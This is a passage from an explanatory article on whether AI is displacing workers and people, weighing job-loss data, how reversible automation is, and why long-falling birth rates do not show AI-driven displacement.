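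Less exposed occupations have made up for most of the lost jobs, but not all of them. This is closer to what happened to telephone operators than to what happened to horses. But the figures cover only firms in the ADP sample, and they count jobs without following individuals, so a would-be analyst now working in a warehouse counts as employed. To find out whether the new jobs are as good as the lost ones, researchers would have to follow the same young people for several years and compare their pay with that of earlier graduates.

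The other difference is how hard it would be to go back. If a translation agency replaced its staff with AI last year and the AI company then tripled its prices, the agency could probably rehire its old translators. After twenty years, many of them would have retired, and the agency would have hired and trained no beginners to replace them. Competition can also make a loss hard to reverse in nature. If grey squirrels fill a wood after a virus kills its red squirrels, the reds do not return just because the virus has gone.

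Researchers can use AI price rises, outages and new regulations to test whether firms can still go back to human workers. If firms hire people again about as quickly as they did a few years earlier, the change is still reversible. Towns that refuse data centres show that people can still block some of the equipment, but refusing a data centre is easier than rebuilding a profession.

The high cost of reversing a change doesn't by itself prove that people are being displaced. Few farms could go back to horses now, yet tractors did not displace people from the economy, because most of those who left farming found other work. It would be worrying if a large and growing group of people had no comparable new role and no affordable way back to their old one. Young workers' difficulties in 2026 could be the beginning of this, but the studies so far cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release,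 which is too short a time to establish either condition.

### Why falling birth rates are not evidence

AI cannot have caused the long decline in birth rates, which may seem like the most obvious human counterpart of failing recruitment. The decline began well before AI. Families in France began getting smaller before 1800, and in the 1970s many European countries fell below about 2.1 children per woman, the level that keeps a population steady without immigration. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

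Birth rates have fallen far enough to matter whatever the cause. In a country where women have 1.4 children on average, each generation is about a third smaller than the last, a much steeper decline than the 3 per cent that could have eliminated the Neanderthals. But exclusion requires a competitor that holds births down by using resources. Birth rates are often lowest in rich countries, where people have more food and living space than their ancestors did, and highest in some of the poorest.

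A population with plenty of food can still be displaced. In Chu's model, the losing population can eat better than the winners and still disappear because it has fewer children. For example, AI might reduce births by keeping young people out of secure jobs or by replacing some of their relationships with chatbots. To detect this, researchers would need to find births falling faster than earlier trends predict, and falling more among people whose work or relationships AI had disrupted than among similar people.

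They would also have to distinguish having fewer children from having them later. If young couples wait five years until they can afford a home, births fall during the wait even if every couple eventually has as many children as it planned. Demographers tell the two apart by counting the children women have had by their mid-forties, so the count for women who were 25 in 2026 will be available in about 2046.
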